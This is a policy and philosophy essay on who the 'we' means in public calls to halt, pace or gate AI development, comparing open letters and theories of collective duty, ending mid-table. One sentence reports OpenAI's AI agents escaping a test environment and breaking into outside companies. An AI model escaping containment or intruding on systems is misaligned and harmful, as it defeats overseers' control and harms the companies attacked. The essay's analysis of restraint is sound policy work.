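# Who "We" Are in Calls to Restrain AI: Identifying the Governments, Companies and People Who Would Have to Act

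## What "we" can mean in a call to restrain AI

A call to restrain AI is a public demand that people stop building more capable artificial intelligence, build it more slowly, or wait until some condition holds. Researchers, company heads and legislators have made such calls, often using "we". In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". The second "we" can only mean the companies that train the models, but the first may also include governments, because Amodei's plan gives them work too. Readers can agree with such a sentence without knowing whether they would have to act. *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*, published in Tech Policy Press, criticized one open letter for demanding immediate action from everyone without assigning any specific obligations.

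### Basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work about as well as people can. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at all intellectual tasks. Companies define superintelligence in slightly different ways, but the term usually refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

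In Washington, "superintelligence" now has another meaning. In September 2026 President Trump ordered executive agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI". The order uses US law's existing definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives that people set, including a spam filter. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the order does not change the wording of statutes, though Trump also asked Congress to adopt the new term in law. California's governor told state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". Anyone drafting a restraint therefore has to say which meaning applies. Around the start of December 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Under the federal definition, that would ban spam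 filters too, which he plainly did not intend.

A frontier developer is an organisation that builds AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are American examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the scientific evidence on AI risk, uses "frontier AI" to mean particularly capable general-purpose AI, so the set of frontier developers changes as the technology advances.

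Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating point operations (FLOP). The largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Developers can estimate this number before training begins, so lawmakers can set a compute threshold, an amount above which a rule applies. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty, would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP. That is a hundredth of 10²⁶ and about a third of the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025. The treaty limits compute as a substitute for limiting what models can do, because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training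 it.

### Halting, pacing and gating

Restraint is the general word for any deliberate limit on building more capable AI. It covers at least three different acts.

Halting means stopping a kind of work altogether, for a fixed period or indefinitely. Sanders's pause and the treaty's ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP are both halts, although the treaty would still allow some smaller training runs, with monitoring for those above 10²² FLOP. Pacing means slowing the growth of capabilities while development continues. Amodei wrote in September that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress, and a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), calls stopping or pausing both infeasible and undesirable. Gating a release means holding back a finished model until it meets a stated condition, such as passing a safety test. Many developers have written gates for themselves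 in frameworks that set out which precautions they will take if a model reaches a given level of danger.

In practice the three overlap. Amodei's account of pacing includes a gate, since he wants companies to take enough time to make their models safe and outside evaluators to confirm that they have. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, an early argument for taking restraint seriously, used "slowing down" more broadly. She included a general fall in the speed of progress, for instance because funding dried up, a shift of effort from riskier work to other work, and a halt to whole categories of work until there is strong confidence in their safety. The policy researcher Miles Brundage objected, in a comment on the essay, that her examples were very different in nature and that some were hardly cases of slowing down AI.

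Brundage's objection matters here because each kind of restraint requires different people to act. A gate requires someone to run the test and someone with the authority to withhold the model. Pacing requires a measure of progress and someone to read it. A halt meant to apply everywhere requires the means to stop every developer able to do the work. Each kind of restraint also leaves different activities unrestricted. A gate on release, for example, still lets the developer use the unreleased model internally, which is where the trouble would start if the worry is AI that speeds up AI research.

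### Four groups behind one pronoun

In its simplest sense, "we" means the people speaking. "We, the forty signatories, think AI development is moving too fast" is true if forty people signed and meant it. The sentence states their opinion and doesn't commit them to anything else.

A much larger "we" includes everyone who would suffer if AI went wrong, as in "We could all lose our jobs, or our lives, to a machine that nobody controls." These people all have a great deal at stake, but most have no way to slow AI development, and some have never heard of the companies building it.

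"We" can also mean the people entitled to decide, as in "We should settle by a vote whether anyone may build such a machine." Being able to stop a project does not make someone a legitimate decision-maker. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, for example, Karpf (2026) objects to leaving the decision to the companies that can carry it out.

Finally, "we" can mean those who must act. Only somebody in control of a training run can promise that "we will start no larger training run until the outside testers have reported." That suggests a rough way to test any "we must" sentence, by changing it to "we will" and asking whether the speaker could keep the promise. If the speaker would first have to persuade someone else, the sentence should have named that person or body instead.

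One individual can belong to all four groups. Amodei speaks, would live with the consequences, has a vote and runs a company that trains frontier models. Most of his readers share the risk but cannot carry out the restraint themselves, so a "we" that sounds natural from him can mislead when they repeat it.

A single sentence can also mix these groups. After OpenAI's own AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into at least two outside companies, its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed slowing down on a podcast. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) quotes him as saying that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give "ourselves" time for society to harden. Developers would do the pacing, possibly with governments behind them, while the time is needed by everyone with a computer to protect. "Ourselves" covers both groups,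 and a listener cannot tell whether Altman was describing a decision for his company, an agreement among rivals or a law he would accept.

A call to restrain AI can easily distinguish the people making it from those who would have to act. In a September 2026 letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI use "we" only for themselves and "them" for the frontier developers, whom they ask to set up a joint pacing arrangement. The companies may not comply, but it is clear from the letter that the request is addressed to them.

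### Grace's complaint

Grace criticized the loose use of "we" in 2022, while discussing why people worried about AI had given so little thought to slowing it down. She admitted to "a longstanding irritation with thoughtless talk about what 'we' should do". She was responding to two objections to restraint. The first was that if "we" slow down, the other side might win. The second was that if "we" ask for regulation, it might spoil "our" relations with the companies building AI. "We" means a country in the first objection and a circle of researchers and activists in the second. Grace asked why anyone was making plans for those groups in particular.

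She thought that people who talk this way usually have one of four parties in mind:

- the AI safety community, meaning the people who work on preventing AI catastrophes
- the United States
- themselves
- themselves and their readers

The list is Grace's impression of conversations around her, and she warned that she had only one person's view of a large community. But her argument doesn't depend on an exact count. These parties are a small part of the world, and if none of them has a good option, somebody else may. They also aren't always the ones a speaker can best influence. Grace allowed that an American is probably more likely to be heard in the United States than in Estonia, though not infinitely more likely. She had recently written to about a thousand machine learning researchers in Asia, and perhaps a hundred wrote back. She found it much like dealing with researchers in the United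 States.

Grace thinks the starkest mistake concerns the fear of betrayal. Some people in AI safety held that pushing for restraint would turn AI researchers, many of them friends, into enemies. Grace does not accept that this would be a betrayal, but even if it were, only the AI safety community could commit it. Many people outside that community have a stake in the outcome and no such friendships to lose, so the objection gives them no reason to hold back. Elsewhere in the essay, she lists scientists, funders, legislators, hardware sellers and journals among those whose choices could slow AI development.

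Her other example is the supposition that the United States would be willing to pass laws against AI risk and holds back only because China would press ahead. Grace concluded that if this is true, China is in an excellent position to reduce the risk, because it could propose that both countries slow down and the United States would agree. People usually take the supposition as a reason to give up, and a person who hears "we" as "we Americans" will not notice the opportunity for China.

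Grace's example assumes that concern about China is what keeps American officials from slowing AI. If they cite China to excuse a choice they would make anyway, a Chinese offer to slow down will fail, although the refusal would at least show that China had not been the obstacle. Basu reports that Trump vowed in September 2026 not to "stifle" AI, so the assumption may not hold for the present White House. Each side would also want a way to check that the other had slowed down. Whether a country gains by racing at all depends on the payoffs, which Grace explores in a set of simple games. These problems do not weaken her point about "we". Amodei's plan has the United States and other democracies seek coordination with authoritarian governments, and Grace's example raises the question of who in Beijing could make the first offer.

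### A form with five blanks

Grace's complaint widens the search for people who could act. To turn a call into a duty, someone has to choose among them and write the choice down. A simple form for this is "*[who]* must *[do what]*, using *[what power]*, on *[what condition]*, or else *[what follows]*."

The sample sentence is "We must slow the building of AI that can do AI research." It is invented but resembles real demands. Amodei writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is increasingly able to build the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a statement on the same subject, by the count in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort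 to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development (text reproduced in Willison, 2026). The sample sentence, by contrast, doesn't name its addressee.

| Blank | What the sample sentence supplies |
|---|---|
| Who acts | "We", which could be any of the four groups |
| What they do | "Slow the building of AI that can do AI research" |
| By what power | Nothing |
| On what condition | Nothing |
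| What follows if they do not | Nothing |

Only the second blank has anything usable in it, and it is vague. "Slow" has no stated speed or baseline. "Building" might mean training a new model, or also letting existing models write code and run experiments for their successors. "AI that can do AI research" could mean a future system that works alone or the models that already do part of the job. A developer could postpone one training run by a week, carry on with everything else, and truthfully say it had slowed down.

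The blank for power describes what lets the named party take the action. A company's directors can refuse to fund a training run and a legislature can forbid one, but a columnist can do neither. The condition states when the duty begins or ends, which may be today, once a test gives a certain result, or only after rivals have agreed to the same duty.

People tend to forget the last blank, which is what happens if the actor doesn't comply. When the five American developers named earlier and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a White House accord on AI safety in September 2026, Trump called it "morally binding", which leaves open what happens to a signatory that breaks its word. The first step of Amodei's plan is also clear about who acts and what they do, but not about the consequences of failing to do it. Each frontier developer is to give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees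 have, and Anthropic has committed to doing this. Amodei compares the arrangement to the supervisors who sit inside banks. Karpf replies that those supervisors are there only because the government requires them, on threat of heavy fines.

With every blank filled, an invented version of the sample sentence might read: "The directors of each frontier developer must cap the computing power that AI agents may use to develop new models, under their authority over the company's budget, from the day an outside evaluator finds that the agents can complete a research project unaided, or else the national regulator will forbid the company's next training run." This may be a poor rule, since the cap has no number, some countries have no such regulator, and the evaluator might be wrong. But each fault is in a specific blank, so a critic can point to it and a drafter can try to fix it.

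## Testing whether a public appeal tells anyone to act

An appeal is a public text, such as an open letter, that calls for restraint, and its addressee is the person or body called on to act. Every signatory agrees to the same words, so the exact wording is the best evidence of what they jointly asked for. Results on the five-blank form differ greatly across five texts published between 2023 and 2026, four of which concern restraint. The fifth, "We Must Act Now", concerns economic change, but critics have made the same objection to it, that readers can't tell who has to do what.

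### Five texts on one form

The demand in *Pause Giant AI Experiments* comes closest to filling in the form. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published the letter on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. Signatories called on "all AI labs" to immediately pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and include "all key actors". If the labs could not arrange this quickly, the signatories wanted governments to "step in and institute a moratorium".

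"Pause Giant AI Experiments" gives an actor, an act, a minimum duration and a fallback. But it doesn't define how to measure "more powerful", set a date for "quickly" or name the governments. It is also unclear whether a lab should stop at once or only when the other key actors stop too. The letter tries to settle the timing by citing OpenAI's statement that "at some point" it might be important for the most advanced efforts to agree to limit the growth of compute used for new models, and it responds, "That point is now."

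The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* does not specify who should act or what they should do. The American nonprofit released the one-sentence statement on 30 May 2023. It starts, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and the rest puts that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war. "Mitigating" has no subject, so each reader can assume that the work belongs to somebody else. Calling the risk a priority also doesn't require any particular action, so a government could do so and still approve a larger data centre.

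The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports going ahead. It is the only one of the five texts that sets a condition for ending the restraint, but it doesn't name anyone to impose the prohibition or to decide whether scientists agree and the public has bought in.

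"We Must Act Now" appeared on 13 July 2026 with more than 200 signatories, including 16 Nobel laureates, according to the organisers' announcement (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *We Must Act Now*, 2026). Three of its four sentences describe what AI may do to the economy. The fourth is a call for "economists, policymakers and technology leaders" to act now by studying how AI far more powerful than today's would change the economy, and by setting up "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" to steer it towards benefiting society. It doesn't specify which group should do which task. Economists can study labour markets but can't set up guardrails. Legislators can, but the appeal doesn't specify which guardrails they should set up.

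*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the employees' statement on automated AI development, is addressed only to the US government. Its signatories ask the government to "support an international effort" to produce technical tools and rules for pacing AI development. The statement had 1,134 signatories at its launch on 28 July 2026, according to Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026), and 1,386 by September. "Support" could mean money, diplomacy or a speech. Even if the government supported the effort and it produced the tools, some unnamed body would still have to decide whether to use them on developers. The signatories wanted slowing down to be an option later and, as Stan points out, did not ask anyone to do it now.

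| Appeal | Who acts | What they do | By what power | On what condition | What follows if they do not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | "All AI labs", then governments | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | Not stated | Immediately, with "all key actors" included | Governments impose a moratorium |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Not stated | Make extinction risk "a global priority" | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
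| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Not stated | Prohibit the development of superintelligence | Not stated | Lasts until scientific consensus and public buy-in | Not stated |
| "We Must Act Now", July 2026 | "Economists, policymakers and technology leaders" | Study the economics of AI and build institutions to steer it | Not stated | "Now" | Not stated |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | The US government | Support an international effort to develop tools for pacing | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

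The power column is empty for all five texts because none identifies a law, budget or contract through which the restraint would take effect. Readers can often guess; a lab controls its own training runs, for example. It is much harder to guess which American agency would support an international effort, or with what money.

### What the addressees did

By 5 May 2023 the pause letter had 27,565 signatures. No leading developer announced a pause, and no government imposed a moratorium on training. Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

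A usable demand must name an actor, an act and a duration, but naming them is not enough. Most of the people who signed had no authority over a large training run. The Future of Life Institute listed researchers at DeepMind and the heads of smaller companies, such as Stability AI, among its prominent signatories, but not the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. The fallback put no pressure on those companies, because no government had promised to step in. Any lab willing to stop also had a reason to wait for its rivals, a difficulty with every shared duty.

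About ten weeks later those three chief executives, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, all signed the extinction statement. Signing didn't require them to change anything at their companies. The statement didn't say who should act, so nobody can report whether they complied. The superintelligence statement has the same defect. No country has adopted the prohibition it calls for, and no particular legislature has had to explain why, because the statement doesn't address one.

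"Pacing the Frontier" can be checked against what the US government has done, and the record is mixed. Some work on frontier models had started before the letter, as its signatories acknowledged. An executive order of 2 June 2026 led to a voluntary framework under which the government reviews such models. The framework was still unpublished on 9 September, when *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from a group of advocates, asked Trump to release it. The White House accord that Trump called morally binding followed later that month. Reviewing a model can help a regulator decide when to slow development, but the review does not itself slow it.

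Trump had little sympathy for slowing down AI. On 13 September he told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). The House Speaker, Mike Johnson, opposed a moratorium and said he would like technology companies to lead on safety. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, told company leaders to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". The next day Trump said all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026). Garekar's *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026) describes Congress as divided and inactive.

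These remarks followed Amodei's September essay, so they are not a formal answer to the employees, but they do bear on the employees' request. Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed a letter calling on the government to act first, and two prominent Republicans then said the companies should. Each side could now say it was waiting for the other. Still, when an appeal names who should act, people can look up that addressee's position and argue with it.

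On 26 September, after a summit in Washington, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*. The White House named the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. This agreement is the nearest thing to an international effort. The channel could help after an accident, but it is not a tool for pacing, although its staff might later discuss one.

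### Görgen's criticism

James Görgen, a policy specialist who advises Brazil's development ministry, wrote the Tech Policy Press essay that faulted "We Must Act Now" for obliging nobody in particular. He also complained that the signatories want guardrails without saying who pays for them, and institutions without saying who controls them. Some executives and co-founders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it. Görgen thought their signing could be read as clear-sightedness from people who know what they are building, or as a way of passing the problem to governments while the commercial race continues.

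The criticism is substantive because a vague demand leaves the details to whoever has a plan ready. Over five weeks in June and July 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each published a proposal for governing AI. In Görgen's view, the economists created demand for institutions, and the companies met it by designing the institutions that would regulate them. The dates weaken this argument a little, because the first proposal came out in June, before the economists' statement, so the company leaders did not need the statement as an opening. Still, a legislator who agreed with the economists and looked for a draft in late July would have found the companies' versions first.

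Görgen is less accurate about the addressees, whom he paraphrases as "governments and industry". This leaves out economists, the one group that most of the signatories could speak for. For that group, they could change "must" to "will" and keep the promise. Some of them did produce work. On 12 August the Stanford Digital Economy Lab announced a revised study that put the employment gap for young workers in jobs exposed to AI at 19%, where Görgen had cited 16% from the same research group. But the study was under way before the statement, so its update is weak evidence that anybody acted because of the appeal.

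Platformer's *The loudest warning about AI and jobs yet* agrees with Görgen that the statement makes no concrete request. Erik Brynjolfsson, the Stanford economist who helped organise the statement, told the New York Times that better data was one of his highest priorities, but the statement contains no request for data. The column cites other people for proposals that a legislature could vote on. The labour economist Kathryn Anne Edwards has called for an overhaul of unemployment insurance, and Molly Kinder of the Brookings Institution has suggested wage insurance and government incentives for employers to hire younger workers.

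### Why organisers choose to be vague

Organisers often leave the details out on purpose. HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter* reports that Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, kept the extinction statement short to unite experts who might disagree on specifics. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) judges that the organisers of "We Must Act Now" won broad agreement by keeping their text "tight and vague".

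The defence of a vague appeal is that it can collect signatures from people who would never agree on a bill. It can also create common knowledge, which means that people know others share their concern. A researcher who privately fears extinction may keep quiet if she thinks her colleagues would laugh, and she can see from a list of their names that they wouldn't. Both the extinction statement and the superintelligence statement came with a note giving common knowledge as an aim. According to this defence, once the concern is public, somebody can follow with a specific demand.

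The superintelligence statement started a dispute over this. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, objected that any workable version of the ban "would not feel nice to sign". Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, replied that people were right to demand a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to put into practice. Tegmark has a point that movements make demands before the terms are defined, but the comparison helps only if somebody eventually writes the definitions and the law.

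There is good evidence that vague texts attract signatories from across the political spectrum. The left-leaning economist Paul Krugman and the right-leaning historian Niall Ferguson both signed "We Must Act Now", which had nearly 2,000 signatures within days. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon had signed the same call for a ban as Prince Harry. The Center for AI Safety called the signatories of that statement the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

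A detailed appeal can still attract many signatures. The pause letter was the most detailed of the five and gathered over 27,000 in about six weeks. The extinction statement launched with about 350, although its organisers wanted experts and public figures rather than a mass petition. The chief executives whom the pause letter had told to act did not sign it, but they did sign the vaguer extinction statement.

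It is harder to tell from the signatures how far the signatories agree. Platformer took the presence of former AI sceptics, including the economist Daron Acemoglu, as a sign that economists' views were converging. But Acemoglu had backed a much stronger demand three years earlier, when he signed the 2023 pause letter. He wrote that "steering" AI in the new statement means turning away from the present focus on AGI, which he regards as an agenda for pushing people out of meaningful work. Executives at companies trying to build AGI signed the same statement, so the signatories agree that someone should steer AI but disagree about the direction.

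Although the pause letter was detailed, the Future of Life Institute (2023) conceded that not every signatory agreed with all of it. Surveys are a better guide to what the public thinks because they also reach people who would not have signed. The institute's polling found 64% support for the position in its superintelligence statement and 5% for the status quo, but these results deserve some caution because the institute was campaigning for that position.

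Vagueness may also protect an appeal from opponents less than its organisers hope. John Cochrane, an economist at the Hoover Institution, attacked "We Must Act Now" for urging policymakers to act "before they have any idea what they're doing", and said he was glad that nobody had steered the development of the steam engine. The signatories had proposed no particular policy, so Cochrane argued against the heavy-handed regulation he expected.

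Some examples support the claim that vague appeals prepare the way for specific ones. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute presented their draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, as an example of how the October 2025 prohibition could work in practice. The treaty names the United States and China as leaders of the coalition that would enforce it, whereas the original appeal did not specify who would have to act. In September 2026 the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, adopted the employees' phrase in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*, which demanded that the two governments discuss the matter at a particular meeting. At least seven signatories of the extinction statement, including Amodei and OpenAI's co-founders Ilya Sutskever and John Schulman, later signed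 "Pacing the Frontier".

None of this shows that the earlier text caused the later one. The institute behind the treaty hardly needed persuading, since its executive director, Nate Soares, had signed the pause letter in 2023. The three years of rapid progress in AI between the seven repeat signatories' two signatures may have moved them more than the first statement did. The appeals also did not steadily become more specific, since the most detailed came first and the vaguest followed about ten weeks later. The draft treaty has the details that the superintelligence statement lacks, but its drafters admit that the political will for it does not exist. A fair test would be whether a government adopts a specific demand that grew out of a vague one, which has not yet happened with any of these five appeals.

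### Signs that the actor is missing

A reader can often tell that an appeal leaves out the actor before filling in the form. Passive verbs are the easiest sign. The superintelligence statement calls for a ban "not lifted" too early, and the pause letter covers the case where a pause "cannot be enacted quickly". Adding "by whom?" to either phrase shows that the actor is missing. Some passives are harmless because the actor follows, as in the pause letter's safety protocols "overseen by independent outside experts". Nouns made from verbs are easier to miss. "A prohibition" and "a moratorium" can sound like things that happen on their own, although somebody has to prohibit or suspend the work.

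"Society" usually stands in for an institution that the writer could have named. The pause letter says that "Society has hit pause on other technologies" and that "we can do so here". Its examples include human cloning and gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous. The gain-of-function pause was a decision by the US government, which stopped funding certain experiments on influenza and two coronaviruses in 2014 and lifted the pause in 2017. This description identifies who acted, what power they used and how long the pause lasted. It also shows why the precedent may not apply to AI, because frontier developers don't depend on federal research grants.

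"The world" also obscures who would have to act. The preamble to "Pacing the Frontier" says "the world lacks" the tools to pace AI, which may well be true but doesn't identify who is responsible for that. "Global" and "international" deserve similar scrutiny when no countries are named. The employees ask for an international effort but name only one country.

"Governments and industry" is more deceptive, because both groups include bodies that can act. Naming them together lets each wait for the other, as Washington and the AI companies did in September. An appeal to governments alone can still be too vague. The Elders' *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* (2026), whose signatories include former presidents and prime ministers, has an active verb and a plain subject, but it calls on "governments worldwide", so no particular government has to reply.

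The sample sentence, "We must slow the building of AI that can do AI research", would pass a quick search for most of these words because it has no passive verb, no "society" and no "world". But it uses "building", a noun made from a verb, without identifying the builders.

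## Why a duty laid on everyone may bind no one

One way to repair the sample sentence is to give it the largest possible subject: "Humanity must slow the building of AI that can do AI research." This fills the first blank on the form and includes every builder, but it has a problem that David Miller, a political theorist at Oxford, described in his lectures *Global Justice and Climate Change* (2008). Miller asked who the "we" is when people say that we must prevent dangerous warming. He argued that if the answer is "human beings collectively", no particular person or group has a defined obligation, and each can pass the responsibility to someone else.

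Some philosophers go further than Miller and deny that humanity can have a duty at all. Their argument depends on the difference between an agent and an unorganised group. An agent is a person or organisation that can make and carry out decisions, such as a company or a legislature. An unorganised group is a set of people or bodies with no shared way to make decisions, such as humanity or "the AI industry".

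### Held's strangers

The modern debate began in 1970 with a paper by the American philosopher Virginia Held, *Can a Random Collection of Individuals Be Morally Responsible?* Her random collections are people who happen to be in the same place. In her best-known example, one passenger in a subway car attacks another while several strangers, who could easily overpower the attacker together, watch and do nothing.

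Held thought the strangers could be responsible as a group for doing nothing if the right action was "obvious to the reasonable person" and its expected outcome "clearly favorable", as quoted in CounterPunch's *Collective Responsibility and Our Moral Compass* (2021). Restraint on AI currently meets neither condition. Amodei wants pacing and rejects a pause, the Future of Life Institute wants a prohibition, and Trump wants to win. Reasonable people also disagree about whether a slowdown would make the world safer or give the lead to somebody less careful.

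Another of Held's examples is closer to AI. A building collapses and traps a man, and three passers-by can't agree on how to free him. Held thought they might be responsible for failing to organise themselves into a group that could choose a method, but not for failing to use the right one, because it wasn't obvious which one that was. Similarly, people who disagree about halting and pacing could be at fault for not creating a way to settle the question.

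Hans Bernhard Schmid, in *Collective Responsibilities of Random Collections*, also thinks that strangers can be to blame as a group. He thinks this depends more on whether they have practical knowledge of what they should be doing together than on whether they are organised. Passengers on a train can get that knowledge by seeing what is happening around them. A chip salesman, a senator and a student using a chatbot share much less of what they see, so Schmid's condition would be hard to meet for AI unless the evidence of danger became much plainer.

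### Collins on groups that cannot decide

The philosopher Stephanie Collins has made the most detailed case against duties for unorganised groups. She starts by conceding that such groups can do things. Her example in *Abilities and Obligations* (2023) is the mob that stormed the US Capitol, which did something none of its members could have done alone. Buyers and sellers together can standardise the price of milk, and humanity can make the Earth uninhabitable. By the same reasoning, the AI industry can slow down, since it would do so if all its members held back at once.

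But Collins denies that being able to do something is enough for a duty to do it. Her argument has two premises:

1. Unorganised groups cannot make decisions.
2. Only something that can make decisions can have an obligation.

It follows that humanity has no obligation to halt climate change, although it probably could.

To defend the first premise, Collins looks for ways a group without a procedure might still decide. Every human being might resolve to halt climate change, but each would have decided separately, and no rule makes a majority's choice count as everyone's. Members of an internet forum might argue until they all agree, but each still makes up her own mind. The hardest case is a set of conditional promises, in which I commit to something if you will and you reply that you will. The philosopher David Velleman argues that two people who do this settle together what both will do.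 Collins compares them to drivers in traffic. If I decide to turn left if the car ahead does, its driver and I have not made a group decision, even if he is watching my indicator and has decided the same about me. Making the promises in public removes some of the oddity, but she still finds only a series of messages followed by two individual decisions.

Conditional promises are common in discussions of restraint, because any developer willing to stop would prefer its rivals to stop too. On Collins's account, when five companies each promise to stop if the others do, each company is responsible only for keeping its own promise. The promises do not create a sixth body called "the industry" that can have a duty.

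Her defence of the second premise starts from what obligations are for. People make demands of adults, companies and states, but not of infants or volcanoes, because a demand is supposed to influence a decision. Collins imagines God or aliens blasting "halt climate change" from a giant loudspeaker. Anyone who heard it would think the order was beyond their power to carry out. Her view also counts against the reply that humanity has the duty but is excused from it. A person with an excuse usually still owes something, such as an apology or compensation, and Collins thinks that a thing unable to decide never owes even that.

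*Collectives' Duties and Collectivisation Duties* (Collins, 2013) argues that when only an organised group could do what is needed and none exists, individuals can still have duties to take steps towards forming one. The new group then takes on the duty to act. Collins's 2019 book, *Group Duties*, extends this with a classification that Gendreau (2020) sets out in a review. A "collective" has a procedure for making decisions, a "coalition" has a shared goal but no procedure, and a "combination" has neither. If someone is drowning near a beach, a collective can send its best swimmer into the water and tell its worst to phone for help. Strangers on the sand have no decision procedure, so each has to watch what the others are doing and fit in with it.

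Anthropic and the US Congress are collectives in this sense. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" are at best a coalition. The frontier developers as a group are closer to a combination, because they don't all want to slow down. A duty can therefore bind Congress, but it can't bind "the AI industry" until the developers set up a body that can decide for them.

### Wringe's defence of duties for humanity

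Bill Wringe, a philosopher at Bilkent University, accepts that a duty has to reach somebody who can act on it, but denies that this must be the party that has the duty. In *Global Obligations and the Agency Objection* (2010), he compares humanity to small children at a theatre. The children are required not to make a lot of noise, but the requirement is addressed to their parents, who must keep the children quiet and not just be quiet themselves.

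Wringe treats humanity the same way. Humanity has the obligation, but the obligation is addressed to its members, whose own duties differ from the group's. In his example, one might think that the German people had a duty in 1945 to hold Nazi officials legally liable. No individual German could do that, and after the defeat no German state existed to do it, but individuals could help to build a state with working courts.

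Wringe (2014), in *From Global Collective Obligations to Institutional Obligations*, argues that humanity has duties because some people have rights that nobody in particular can fulfil. His example is a starving person in a failed state, whose neighbours are also starving and whose government controls nothing. If no one has a duty to her, her right to food disappears when she needs it most. Wringe therefore makes humanity the "obligation-bearer of last resort", and each person must do what they can to promote forms of organisation that could meet the need. He restricts this to obligations whose breach would cause many serious violations of basic rights, because a problem like litter doesn't justify a world government. A duty to prevent a large AI catastrophe would easily meet that condition.

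Collins and Wringe would both tell a person who hears "humanity must slow AI" to help create or strengthen a body that can make decisions, but they disagree about why the person has this duty. Wringe derives it from the group's duty, and objects that Collins treats it as a moral fact with no further explanation. Wringe also leaves more room for several bodies to share the work, which suits AI better than a single world regulator would. The philosopher Anne Schwenkenbecher has objected that Wringe confuses humanity's duty to act with the individual's duty to help it organise. Wringe replies that the two duties are distinct, but that the first explains the second.

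Björnsson (2020), in *Group duties without decision-making procedures*, contests Collins's defence of the view that a group needs a decision-making procedure before it can have duties. Wringe (2025), in *What Can We Do?*, argues against that view from regret. When people fail to prevent a harm that they could have prevented by organising, he thinks they can rightly regret what "we" failed to do, even though no agent at the time could have prevented it. That regret would make little sense if the group had never had a duty. Collins could answer that each person is regretting her own failure to help organise. People probably feel both kinds of regret, and the feeling alone seems unlikely to settle whether the group had a duty.

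Someone drafting a duty can mostly leave the argument unresolved. Wringe admits that his view often makes it unclear which individual owes what. He doesn't regard this as a fault, since people in complicated situations spend a lot of time working out their obligations. But a drafter still has to work out who owes what. A cabinet minister and a hairdresser both belong to humanity, and "as far as it is in your power" requires very different things of them.

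### Miller's grounds for choosing who must act

Miller had already set out a method for choosing in *National Responsibility and Global Justice* (2007), a book that deals with global poverty. He starts from a bad situation that somebody ought to put right, and looks for connections that single out one party from everybody else. Dzah (2017), in *Collective Remedial Responsibility and Historical Injustice*, lists six of them:

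- causing the situation
- being responsible for it as an outcome of one's own choices
- being morally at fault
- benefiting from it
- having the capacity to remedy it
- belonging to the same community as the people harmed

The second of these lies between cause and fault. Collins (2016), in *Distributing states' duties*, describes it as a case where a result goes on someone's account although the person may have done nothing blameworthy. A developer that tested a model carefully and still released something harmful would be in that position. Applied to the main groups involved in AI, Miller's grounds give different answers:

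| Ground | Frontier developers | Chip suppliers | Governments | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause or outcome | Strong, because they train the models | Indirect, through the hardware they sell | Indirect, through what they fund and permit | Slight, through demand |
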